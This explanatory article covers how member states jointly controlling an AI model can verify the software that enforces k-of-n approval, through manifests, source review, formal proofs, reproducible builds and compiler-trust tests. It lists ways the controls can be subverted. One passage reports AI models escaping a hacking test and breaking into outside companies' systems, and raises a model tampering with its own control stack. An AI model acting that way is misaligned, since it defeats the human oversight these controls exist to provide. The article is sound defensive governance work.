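# How States Sharing Control of an AI System Can Verify the Software That Enforces It

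## What each member state must be able to check

When states share control of an AI system, they hold one AI model jointly, and nobody can run, copy or train it until enough of them agree. Researchers call the general idea shared model governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines it strictly, requiring all parties to agree before training or inference (running a finished model). One way to build shared control is with cryptographic keys. Each member state (a state with a key and a say in the project) signs its consent, and a program counts the signatures before it unlocks the model.

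That program belongs to the control stack, which is all the software and firmware that determines whether anyone may decrypt, run, copy or train the jointly held model. The member states depend on it entirely, and most of them will not normally have anyone on site with the machines. Each state therefore needs a way to check, without taking a partner's word, that the machines enforce the rule it agreed to.

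### Plans for a joint laboratory

Most current plans start from states' dependence on foreign models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. It proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", states that have their own researchers, data and computers but too few to keep up alone. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* makes a similar case for middle powers. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) points to the summer of 2026, when Anthropic opened its Claude Mythos 5 model to European bodies on 2 June and, ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. Access returned on 1 July, when Washington lifted the order.

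*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allies with a computing cluster that could withstand espionage by states. It also considers sending the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which in effect are the model) to licensed bodies in each participating country, so that each country would physically hold a copy. Such projects are often called a "CERN for AI", but RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found five different concepts behind that label. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expressed hope that such a body could bring hostile states into one project, but doubted that anyone had yet proposed a satisfactory way to govern it.

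The nearest thing to a real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), it will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* describes it as a non-profit company with a consortium of states as its shareholder, due to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. The founders have not settled the licences for its models or their parameters, and Libnanews mentions no scheme in which each state holds a key, the kind of control at issue here.

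### Why keys do not enforce a decision

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key. Anybody can check it with the matching public key. If a state signs "run version 3 on Monday" and somebody changes "run" to "copy", the check fails. Under k-of-n approval, an action needs valid signatures from at least k of n members.

The internet already relies on a rule of this type. Computers check that an entry in the Domain Name System, the directory that turns names into machine addresses, is genuine by following a chain of signatures that starts from a root key. According to BTW Media's *dnssec key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, it takes three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate the key and five of seven holders of key shares to recover certain master material. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires that the seven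 officers come from separate organisations with no affiliation to the bodies that run the root. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a witness to the key ceremonies in Culpeper, Virginia, describes staff working in an inner secure zone while outsiders watch.

BTW Media adds that threshold control solves only the narrow problem of one stolen credential, or one person's decision, being enough. That guarantee protects an AI model less well than it protects the root key. The root key produces public signatures that anyone can inspect, but a model must be decrypted to be useful, and a stolen copy leaves no public trace.

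A program controls access to the model by counting the member states' signatures, and this protection can fail even if every state's key is safe in its own capital. Someone may have altered one line of the program so that it returns "approved" for any input. The program may count five signatures from one state as the consent of five states, accept last month's signatures a second time, or treat consent to run the model as consent to copy it. Or the program may count correctly, but a maintenance tool elsewhere in the control stack can write the decrypted weights to a disk without requiring any signatures.

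Secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, can replace some of the counting with mathematics. It splits a decryption key so that any k shares rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing about it. With k = 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is one point on the line. One point is compatible with every possible height, so it takes a second to fix the line. For k = 5, the line becomes a curve of degree four, which takes five points to fix, so a bug in a counting program cannot make fewer than five shares reveal the key. But some machine must combine the five shares, and its software then has the whole key and could keep it for later use.

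A more radical option is never to assemble the model in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes model splitting, in which each party holds a separate part of the parameters, and methods for computing on encrypted or divided data. With plain splitting, no two states hold the same part, so every member has a veto and one absent member stops the laboratory. A rule requiring agreement from, say, five of seven members needs a more flexible mechanism, which in practice has been software.

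To check software, the states need a way to identify it exactly. They can use a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whatever the file's size, so two officials could compare their copies of the control stack over the telephone. Matching hashes show that the copies are identical, but not whether the program is any good.

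Each member state must also be able to check the firmware, the software stored in a device's components that starts them up and runs them. On a laptop, for example, firmware runs before the operating system starts. Malicious firmware in a server could change each program as it loads, after the member states had compared hashes.

### What hardware can contribute

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to the program by sending a signed report of which software it has loaded. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration the institute built with the start-up Mithril Security, in which a "custodian" leases a model to a "borrower" who owns the machine but must not see the weights. According to Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration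 with the Future of Life Institute*, the custodian sends the model only after the protected environment has proved its identity and shown that nobody has tampered with it. The custodian can also meter usage and switch the model off.

The institute said the demonstration was not yet ready for deployment, because it ran on slow general-purpose processors and still needed defences against particular hardware attacks. Cloud companies sell services that work on the same principle, releasing a decryption key only after a valid attestation. All of these arrangements have a single owner who decides, but a joint laboratory has several owners who may not trust each other.

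The most developed proposal for that harder case is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that rival states could settle many disputes about AI if they had a trusted third party to inspect and report, but are very unlikely to find one. They propose using the hardware itself instead. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, monitors the data going in and out, and can encrypt data and sign claims about the chip's work. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device wipes its secrets, including its private signing key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor should also withstand attacks that get through the enclosure.

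The guarantee processor can either just report or enforce rules. Those rules could be set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states, which would also have to sign any change. Petrie and colleagues mention a rule that large new training runs need the approval of several states, which would build k-of-n approval into the chip. States would still need to verify software, because the guarantee processor runs firmware too, so Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and auditable.

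Nobody has built a full flexHEG. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and think that a very high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve. They concede that states with enough mutual trust may not need the device. In 2026, the hardware side consists of commercial attestation and key release, a few demonstrations and a detailed proposal, and no joint laboratory uses the full chain of checks.

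### An invented laboratory

An example helps to keep the steps concrete. It is invented, and its seven states have nothing to do with the seven behind EFAI.

States A to G jointly own an AI model. Five of the seven must approve running it, copying it or training it further. The model runs on 1,250 servers in state A, which makes A the host state. A company in state B designed the processors. The weights are stored encrypted on disk, and a few key servers release the decryption key when they have five valid approvals.

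Seven states can vote yes or no in 128 combinations. The key servers should open for the 29 with at least five approvals (21 with exactly five, seven with six, and one with all seven) and stay shut for the other 99. A programmer could test every case in an afternoon. That test doesn't cover most of the danger, which comes from everything else the control stack does and from the possibility that the tested program is not the one running in state A.

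### Who might cheat

The developer, the team that writes the control stack, can tamper with it most easily. The developer could hide a back door in the source code, or publish clean source code and deliver a program built from different code.

State A has the machines, so its technicians could open a server, tap its memory, or reinstall an old version of the control stack with a known hole. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), encrypting the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them would probably not survive physical attacks, such as extracting a chip's private key, without substantial hardening. Abecassis and colleagues have similar worries about foreign computing providers, which could plant vulnerabilities or cut off access in a crisis. State A could cut off access by locking the doors, and no software check would prevent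 that.

The chip designer in state B could build processors that sign false reports about what they are running, or state B could compel the designer to hand over the signing keys. Petrie and colleagues accept that an early international system would not be entirely trustworthy, partly because nobody would have inspected the production of its chips. The problem could be worse in a real partnership than in this invented case. Abecassis and colleagues note that, in practice, computing power for bridge powers comes from United States processors, so a real partnership might depend on a designer in a state that is not a member.

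Cheating is harder to define for a group of members, because five states that approve a copy are following the rules. They would be cheating if they hid it from F and G, or secretly installed a control stack that no longer counted those two states' votes. A smaller group can be just as dangerous. A and B are three votes short of the majority the rule requires, but between them they have the building and the chip.

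An outside intruder would find it easier to break into the one computer on which the developer builds the program than to steal signing keys from five governments.

The last possible source of tampering is the AI system itself, if it can reach the control stack. This looked more speculative before July 2026, when, as Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount, OpenAI lost control of several models during a test of their hacking skills. The models escaped the closed environment, got online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. These episodes show that a capable model may attack the software around it even when nobody has told it to. Neither shows a model defeating a well-built control stack, because OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for the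 test and Anthropic had misconfigured its environments. In the invented laboratory, the model runs on the same servers whose software is supposed to restrain it.

### Five questions

To guard against these suspects, a member state such as F, which has no chip industry and hosts none of the machines, must be able to answer five questions about the control stack.

1. Is the source code what the members agreed? A back door in the agreed source would pass every later check.
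2. Does the program come from that source? People read source code, but machines run the translated program, and whoever does the translation can slip something in.
3. Does every member see the same program? The developer could show F a harmless version and send state A another.
4. Is that the program the machines are running? A single server out of 1,250 with different software is enough to leak the weights.
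5. Are the machines genuine? The evidence on the fourth question comes from the hardware, and a processor that someone has opened, imitated or designed to deceive can sign a false report.

The order matters because each answer depends on the ones before it. If nobody has read the source code, even a perfect set of reports from state A proves only that 1,250 servers are running the same program.

State F need not do all the work alone. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that an attestation is only as useful as the authority that verifies it, and suggests that a coalition of states could agree on a shared authority. This would save a small state a great deal of money and scarce expertise. But the shared authority could cheat, or a larger member could pressure it, so F would still want to be able to repeat any check itself.

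## Agreeing on the version: specification, source review and manifest

Before state F can check anything, the seven states of the invented laboratory must agree on what to check. They list every component in the control stack, write down what each should do, and review the source code against that description. They then record the agreed version in a release manifest, a signed document containing that version's hashes and settings.

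### The inventory

A component belongs on the list if a malicious version of it could release the decryption key, expose the decrypted model or change the rules. In the invented laboratory, that includes at least:

- the boot firmware and the processor's microcode (low-level instructions inside the chip), which run before any other software
- the firmware of the trusted execution environment
- the management controller, a small separate computer in each server that technicians use to restart or reinstall the machine remotely
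- the operating system and its drivers, and the firmware of the network cards and AI chips, which can read the server's memory
- the key-release program and the cryptographic library it uses to check signatures
- the software that runs the model and so handles the decrypted weights
- the installer, which can replace any of the other software
- the clock, if approvals expire, because anyone who sets it back can revive an old approval
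- the policy file, which holds the members' public keys and the number of approvals that each action needs.

The policy file is easy to forget because it is data, not a program. Suppose the states leave it off the list. State F reads the source, rebuilds the key-release program and receives genuine reports that every server is running the right software. A technician in state A then changes the number of approvals required in the policy file from five to two. States A and B can now unlock the model by themselves, and every check still passes because none covers the policy file.

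State F has to read each item on the list or take it on trust, so the states should shorten the list before they review it. Extra features can add a lot of code to review. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, reviewed Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the trusted execution environment in Intel's server processors. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines to its core firmware, the TDX Module, for features such as moving a protected program to another server while it runs. A joint laboratory could instead stop the model and restart it elsewhere, but reviewers would have less code to read only if Intel supplied firmware without the migration feature.

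AWS, Amazon's cloud company, has put a smaller core into commercial use. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a component that controls all access to customers' data, while the rest of the virtualisation software has to go through a narrow set of commands. Its small code base makes it easier to audit. The laboratory's key servers could likewise use one small program to count approvals and release the key. The software on the 1,250 servers that run the model is harder to shrink, because the model needs drivers, AI libraries and an operating system, and the Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines.

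### The specification

Reviewers cannot judge whether code is right until somebody has written down what it should do. For the key servers, the central rule might read:

> Release the key only if at least five different member states have signed the same request, the request names the action, the model, the manifest version and a time window, and nobody has used the request before. Otherwise, release nothing and record the refusal.

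The first sentence rules out the three ways of miscounting consent described earlier by using the word "different", naming the action and banning reuse.

The second sentence covers far more cases than the first, because a request can be malformed in endless ways. Beyer, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study in Firmware Verification*, call these cases the negative space and note that ordinary testing covers them poorly. They found nine issues in Intel's TDX Module and its specification, all of which Intel confirmed and fixed. They took the properties they tested from the written specification, and where it was ambiguous or incomplete they had to interpret it as best they could. In a joint laboratory, two states could read an ambiguous sentence differently and each accuse the other of cheating.

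### Who reads the source

Each member state should have the right to send its own reviewers. The best recent evidence of what they would need comes from Google's 2025 review of TDX. It took five researchers six months, so a state that sends two people for a week should not expect to find much. Intel gave the researchers documentation, source code and guidance, and they also had a server for testing attacks, which Google's earlier review had lacked. They found five vulnerabilities, even though Google had already reviewed version 1.0 with Intel and Microsoft had reviewed version 1.5. One of the vulnerabilities let the host's software fully compromise a protected virtual machine.

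The states can publish the source or restrict it to a secure room. Vendors often prefer a room because it protects their trade secrets, and Huawei accepted a similar arrangement when it let British reviewers examine its code at a dedicated evaluation centre. But reviewers in a room usually have less time and fewer tools, and these limits matter more now that AI can do part of the reading. Swidowski and colleagues had Google's Gemini search 97 of the module's functions for one known type of leak. The search took five hours and produced about 200 reports, which people spent three days narrowing to 16 plausible ones. Intel had already fixed nine of these, five were new, and two were not exploitable on the current hardware. A small state could run that kind of search, but not if its reviewers have to leave their computers outside the room. Publication also helps attackers search, but in a joint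 laboratory the most likely attackers are members who can read the code anyway, so the case for publishing is stronger than usual.

The states should record every finding in a shared register, along with the hash of the affected file, who reported the finding, how serious it is and which version fixes it. Google's report is a fair model. It separates vulnerabilities from lesser bugs, gives the versions in which Intel fixed the vulnerabilities, and describes attacks the team tried without success. Failed attacks are worth recording because they show what reviewers have already examined. The register should also list what nobody has reviewed.

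Vendor firmware will probably make up most of that last list. Google's team could not get the source code of MCHECK, a component that checks the processor's configuration, and describes it as undocumented, closed source and complex. Seven states buying together might get better terms, such as permission to read the source in a secure room or to have it read by a reviewer they all accept. They could also choose open components. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests building on OpenTitan and Caliptra, which are open designs for security chips, and on the seL4 operating-system kernel, but notes that such projects usually have limited resources. If neither route works, the states can still list the unread firmware by its hash, which lets them detect changes, but they have to trust the vendor about what the firmware does.

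### What formal verification proves

Formal verification replaces some of the reading of source code with a mathematical proof. Engineers write the specification in a formal language, and a computer checks a proof that the code meets it for every possible input. State F could rerun the check on its own computers, so it would not need to trust whoever wrote the proof. It would still have to read the specification and the proof's assumptions.

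The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel that keeps programs isolated from one another. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C when its developers completed the first proof in 2009, and the proof covered 7,500 of those lines. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. The project took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and the team thought it could repeat the work in under ten. The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during verification.

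The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since then, although people have found some in unverified parts, including the boot code and the versions for several processor cores. This is the project's own account, but it fits what the proof covers. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that the boot code and a few hundred lines of assembly code are correct, that nobody has tampered with the hardware, and that other devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. On some processors, a further proof covers the compiled program, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

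Two of these assumptions are hard to meet in the invented laboratory, because State A has physical control of the hardware, and AI chips and network cards routinely read and write memory directly. A proof of the kernel also would not cover the key-release program running on top of it, which would need its own proof.

A study of Intel's TDX Module shows how hard it is to verify firmware that was not designed to be verified. Beyer and colleagues, one of whom works at Intel, chose 22 of the module's 108 interface functions and turned them into 418 small verification problems. A typical problem is to check whether a function returns the right error when it receives an invalid address. They ran six automatic tools on each problem, and 59% of the problems were solved by at least one tool. Three of the tools solved none, largely because they could not handle the way firmware is written. The study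 took ten to twelve person-months and did not examine whether secrets can leak between protected programs, which a joint laboratory would care about most.

*From Benchmarks to Proofs* (Huang, 2026) gives Intel's account of this study and of parallel work with Princeton University. That work verified eight sequences of calls, such as the steps that set up a protected virtual machine. Huang calls verifying real firmware a research challenge, "not a solved problem". Some tools misread firmware code and gave wrong answers without reporting an error, so F should not rely on a single tool.

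Results are better when engineers plan for proof from the start. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs for the AWS component, including proofs that one customer's virtual machine cannot read or alter another's private data. Mulligan says the proof of correct behaviour covers all operations, while Saidi's later launch post limits the verification to the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. State F would want to know exactly which functions a proof covers before relying on it. Outsiders have to rely on AWS's own claims until third parties inspect the source and proofs, which AWS plans to allow.

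Size remains the main limit on formal verification. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook et al.) cites a survey of 32 verified systems in use, in which even the largest efforts covered at most hundreds of thousands of lines of code and took specialist teams several person-years. AI may reduce this effort, and Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes using AI agents to help verify cryptographic code. For now, a realistic aim would be to formally verify the key-release program and the kernel beneath it, and to rely on review and testing for the rest.

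### How a deliberate weakness survives review

A proof that code matches its specification does not rule out a weakness in the specification itself. Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make keys, had such a weakness. The US standards agency, NIST, included the method in a 2006 standard. It used two fixed constants, and whoever chose them could do so in a way that gave them a secret number for predicting the output. Nobody else could tell from the constants whether anyone held such a number. A program could therefore follow the standard exactly and still produce keys that an outsider could guess.

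Suspicion fell on the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had advised NIST. Aarne and Petrie treat deliberate sabotage as speculation, but the failure of the review is well documented. NIST quotes its advisory committee on the "shortcomings and procedural weaknesses" that let the method in despite known concerns. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014), NIST had too few experts of its own and trusted the NSA too much. The cryptographer Ron Rivest, a member of the committee, thought the direct harm might be small because few people may have used the method. Threatpost reports that he worried more about NIST's credibility, since its other standards developed with the NSA now needed critical review too.

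State F could easily find itself in NIST's position, relying on cryptographers from state B because it has few of its own. Aarne and Petrie propose that the partners justify every design choice in detail, so that a choice without a good reason stands out. For a constant, the developer could publish the calculation that produced it, such as hashing the text of the states' treaty, so that anyone could repeat it.

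This would make sabotage harder, but when several options are equally easy to justify, a dishonest developer can still pick the one it knows how to exploit. Nobody writes a justification for a missing check, either, and a deliberate omission looks like an ordinary mistake. The justifications are also useful only if the people reviewing them have the expertise to judge them. The Register (2014) reports that the committee said NIST could consult the NSA but must be able to assess the agency's advice and reject it when necessary. Small member states could pool their experts to reach that standard. Aarne and Petrie accept that very suspicious states may still insist on designing the components jointly from scratch.

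### A sample release manifest

Once the reviewers have finished, the states need to pin down the exact version they approved. The manifest below is invented, with shortened hashes.

| Field | Sample entry | Cheat it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Source hash | 4be1…90 | The developer shows reviewers one source and builds from another |
| Toolchain hash | c07d…3a | The developer uses a doctored compiler |
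| Build instructions | Build script and settings, debug mode off | The developer builds honest source with a setting that skips the signature check |
| Program hashes | One for each program and firmware file | Someone swaps a file after the build |
| Expected measurements | One for each type of server | State A loads an extra program, or starts the machine in an unsafe mode |
| Policy-file hash | 81fa…6c | State A lowers the threshold or replaces F's public key |
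| Version number | 3 | State A reinstalls version 2, which has a known hole |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027 | State A refuses updates and keeps running version 3 indefinitely |
| Signatures | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | Some members approve a version without telling the others |

The source hash must cover every outside library, because otherwise the developer could download a different copy on the day of the build. The toolchain hash identifies the compiler and other programs that turn source into machine code, but it does not prove that they are free of malicious code. For vendor firmware that the states cannot read or build, the first three fields stay empty and should be marked as empty in the manifest.

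A program hash identifies a file on disk, whereas a machine takes a measurement as it loads the software. A server can hold the right files but have loaded something else, so program hashes and measurements are not redundant.

The version number and expiry date work only if the machines enforce them. In TDX, Intel already gives each trusted component a comparable security version number, which the system checks against a minimum at startup and includes in attestation reports. An expiry date also carries a political risk, because the laboratory stops if the members cannot agree on a new manifest before the old one expires. If a new manifest needs five signatures, any three states can shut the laboratory down by withholding theirs.

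Five signatures may also be too few, because five states could approve a new policy file that removes F and G, and the machines would accept it. Requiring all seven to sign any change to the policy file would prevent this, but it would also give each state a veto over those changes. The states should also exchange their public keys in person before they sign the first manifest. If F received the other six keys from the developer along with the software, the developer could have generated all six itself.

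## Making the same source give the same program everywhere

The seven states now have a signed manifest that lists a source hash and a set of program hashes. State F has reviewed the source, but state A's servers will run a program compiled from it, and an attacker can alter the program during compilation. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and added their own code to an update. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable builds*, point out that the source repository never changed, so investigators discovered the tampering only when they examined the build machines. By then the update had reached many companies and government bodies.

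State F can detect this kind of attack by compiling the agreed source itself and comparing hashes. The comparison only works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source gives a bit-for-bit identical program wherever anyone compiles it. Most software needs extra work before it builds this way.

### Why two honest builds differ

A program can pick up details of the computer that built it, or of the moment when the build ran.

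| Cause | How it changes the program | Cure |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current date into the program | Use one agreed date |
| File order | One computer lists the source files alphabetically, another in the order someone saved them | Sort the files first |
| Paths | The program contains the name of the folder where the build ran | Agree on one folder name |
| Locale | Language, region and time-zone settings change how a tool sorts words or writes dates | Fix the settings |
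| Parallel compilation | Several processor cores work at once, and a tool joins the pieces in the order they finish | Join the pieces in a fixed order |
| Random seeds | A tool uses random numbers to name or arrange parts of the program | Fix the seed |
| Embedded signatures | Each new signature on the same file can be different | Store signatures separately |
| Unpinned dependencies | The build downloads the latest version of a library, which may change overnight | Name the exact version by its hash |

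Timestamps are the most common culprit. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, a conference talk, lists the usual causes as "timestamps" six times over, followed by build paths and then "all the rest". This small program has the problem:

```c
#include <stdio.h>

int main(void) {
    puts("Key server, built " __DATE__ " " __TIME__);
    return 0;
}
```

The compiler replaces `__DATE__` and `__TIME__` in the source with the date and time of the build. Suppose state D compiles the program at 09:14:07 and state F compiles it one second later. The two compiled programs differ by one character, but their hashes look unrelated. The states can't tell from the hashes whether the programs differ only in their build times or one contains a back door.

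Many build tools accept a setting called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which replaces the clock with a fixed number of seconds counted from the start of 1970. Both states can run:

```
SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1798761600 gcc keyserver.c -o keyserver
```

Both copies now contain midnight on 1 January 2027, and the hashes match if the two states use the same compiler and libraries. Deleting the date from the program would work too. Bitcoin Core (2021) is the main software of the Bitcoin network, and its developers patched NSIS, a tool that makes Windows installers, to respect the same setting.

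### A procedure for identical builds

The states begin by pinning the source, which means identifying it by hash and accepting nothing else. A version label is not enough, because the code released under it can differ from the code that was reviewed. In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, the malicious file was in the archive that the maintainer prepared for release but not in the public repository, where reviewers would have looked. State F should therefore build from the repository snapshot that it reviewed. Labels can also point to the wrong source by accident. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, reports that in a study of 2,984 Python packages, Li, Jiang and colleagues found that matching by version label failed for 15% of them.

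The tools and libraries need pinning as well, and there may be thousands of them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines 48 open-source projects that together make up a typical AI system. The projects have 4,664 direct dependencies and pull in 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in all. The laboratory would need only some of these packages, but still too many to track by hand. The toolchain hash in the manifest should therefore cover a machine-readable list of every package's version and hash.

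Next, the states download everything on the list, check the hashes, and disconnect from the network before compiling. If a build script then tries to fetch something that isn't on the list, the build fails and the reviewers find out.

They also give every build the same folder names, user name, language, time zone and clock setting. They can then vary these conditions on purpose to check whether they missed anything. Reproducible Builds maintains a tool for this called disorderfs, which makes the file system behave unpredictably, for example by returning files in a different order.

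The states should compile the program without its signature, compare hashes, and only then attach the signature from a separate file. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that typical signature methods use a fresh random number each time, and that making this number predictable could expose the private key. State F also could not recreate the developer's signature, because it does not have the developer's key. If a firmware image contains a signed boot loader, the states first reproduce the unsigned boot loader, then add its signature file to the pinned inputs and build the rest of the image around it.

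### How close large projects have come

Debian, a free operating system made of tens of thousands of packages, has worked on the problem for more than a decade. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if its rebuilders cannot reproduce it, and blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers (2026) added in a follow-up message that the rule has exceptions, and Levsen says that older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

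Levsen's figures, also from May 2026, come from rebuilding the packages that Debian distributes. For the next release, forky, 97.2% of packages for ordinary Intel and AMD processors came out identical, and 512 source packages failed. The rate was 95.6% for the current release, trixie, and 82.7% for its security updates, although the last figure is based on a small number of packages.

These tests recreate the environment of the original build as closely as possible. A separate dashboard from Reproducible Builds deliberately varies the environment and gives a lower rate for forky, 95.4%, with 3.3% of packages differing and 0.9% failing to build. A joint laboratory can use both methods, varying the environment before a release to expose hidden faults and recreating the original environment afterwards to check that the released program came from the agreed source.

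Most of the remaining failures have simple causes. Reproducible Builds' list of new problems for July 2026 includes a tool that inserts the build date, packages that contain their own log files, and a font editor whose output depends on the time zone. A few are harder to fix from outside, such as a compiler for the D language that puts apparently random content into the programs it produces.

The laboratory does not need all of Debian, and a small selection of its packages can be more reproducible than the whole. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds reported that a basic Debian system image had become 100% reproducible. Levsen calls reaching 100% a political decision rather than a technical one. The seven states choose their own components, so they could decide to reject any that do not reproduce.

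Results elsewhere are more mixed. According to the June report, a study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann of Nix, a system that records the exact inputs of every package, found that up to 93% of packages were identical in 2024. Builds can also become harder to reproduce as they age. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android software, had already reproduced once. They built 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, or about 78% of the total. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. The states should therefore keep their own copies of every tool and library, or state F may be unable to recheck version 3 in 2030.

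Python packages are the most worrying case, because so much AI software uses them. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues rebuilt 12,180 popular releases with two tools, which produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. A program they wrote to ignore harmless differences accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. To rely on that program, State F would have to trust its rules for which differences are harmless, and the hashes would still not match the manifest. The states would be safer compiling the Python libraries themselves under pinned conditions and listing the resulting hashes.

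### How Bitcoin Core uses Guix

Bitcoin Core is a close real-world comparison for the control stack because a hidden change to the program could let somebody steal a lot of money, and its users have no central authority to vouch for it. Its developers build releases with Guix, a package manager that compiles each program in an isolated environment from an exact list of inputs.

Kaburu's *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide* describes the process for version 31.0. Several people independently compile the same source on their own computers, leaving out the signatures that Windows and macOS require, and compare hashes of the results. They then attach these signatures and hash the results again. The signatures come from a separate repository, according to instructions that Firo, another cryptocurrency, adapted from Bitcoin Core. The builders publish their results for anyone to check.

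The builders do not all need to have the same version of Guix installed. One contributor to a developers' discussion, *guix* (2025), notes that the build uses a "time machine", a Guix function that fetches one fixed version of Guix and its packages and builds with that. The process also needs little disk space. Bitcoin Core's instructions list 16 gigabytes, plus 8 for each type of computer the program should run on, so a small state could easily do the same for the key-release program. Doing it for the operating system and AI libraries on the 1,250 servers would take much more work.

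Bitcoin Core says it also chose Guix because builders can audit and reproduce their compiler and other tools instead of downloading them ready-made. If all seven states download the same tampered compiler, they will all build the same compromised program, and their hashes will match.

### Thompson's compiler attack

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this attack in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack works because a compiler is itself a program, usually compiled by an earlier version of itself.

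An attacker first changes the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises one particular program, such as the key-release program, and inserts a back door while compiling it. Reviewers would notice this code, so the attacker adds a second change that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. The attacker compiles this version once, installs the result, and deletes the malicious source.

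The source code of both the key-release program and the compiler is now clean, so State F can read every line and find nothing wrong. But when F compiles the clean compiler source with the compromised compiler, it gets another compromised compiler, which then puts the back door into the key-release program. F gets the same result however many times it recompiles the compiler.

### Wheeler's diverse double-compiling

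The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack and described it in full in his 2009 dissertation. The test uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the first. Suppose the seven states use compiler X. State F has X's program file and source code, and obtains compiler T, written by other people.

1. F compiles X's source with X. The result should be identical to X. If it differs, F has the wrong source or the build is not reproducible, and F has to fix that before going on. A compromised X passes this step, because it copies its hidden code into the result.
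2. F compiles X's source with T and gets a new compiler, X1. Its file looks different from X, because T translates source into machine code in its own way. But it should behave as X's source prescribes.
3. F compiles X's source again, this time with X1, and gets X2.
4. F compares X2 with X. If they are identical, X matches its source.

The test works because X and X1 are supposed to be two translations of the same source. If both are faithful, they behave the same way on the same input, so both should turn X's source into the same file. If X contains Thompson's hidden code, X1 does not, because T never inserted it. X2 is then also free of the hidden code and differs from X.

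The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- T does not contain an attack that affects this compilation. T may have other bugs and even other back doors.
- T can compile X's source correctly, which is not always true when a compiler's authors use unusual features of their own language.
- X gives the same output every time for the same input.
- The computer on which F runs the test, including the program that compares the files, is honest.
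- Somebody has reviewed X's source, because a back door written openly in the source would be in both X and X2.

A mismatch could therefore have an innocent cause, and F would need to investigate it. Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler that contained a deliberate attack.

The method suits a group of states that distrust one another, because each can choose its own T. State C might use a commercial compiler, while state F uses one from twenty years ago on a computer that has never been online. An attacker who wanted X to pass every state's check would have to corrupt every T in advance, without knowing which ones the states would pick.

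### Building a compiler from a readable seed

Bootstrapping avoids relying on any large ready-made compiler. The builders start with a seed, a program that does little more than turn hexadecimal digits into machine code and is small enough for a person to check byte by byte. They use it to build a slightly more capable tool from readable source, then use that tool to build the next. After several rounds they have a simple C compiler. It can compile an old version of GCC, which can compile newer ones.

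The Guix developers announced in 2023 that they had traced their packages back to a seed of 357 bytes. The build instructions for Feather Wallet, another cryptocurrency program, have linked to that announcement since 2024 and say that the program's build environment can be built from source "all the way down".

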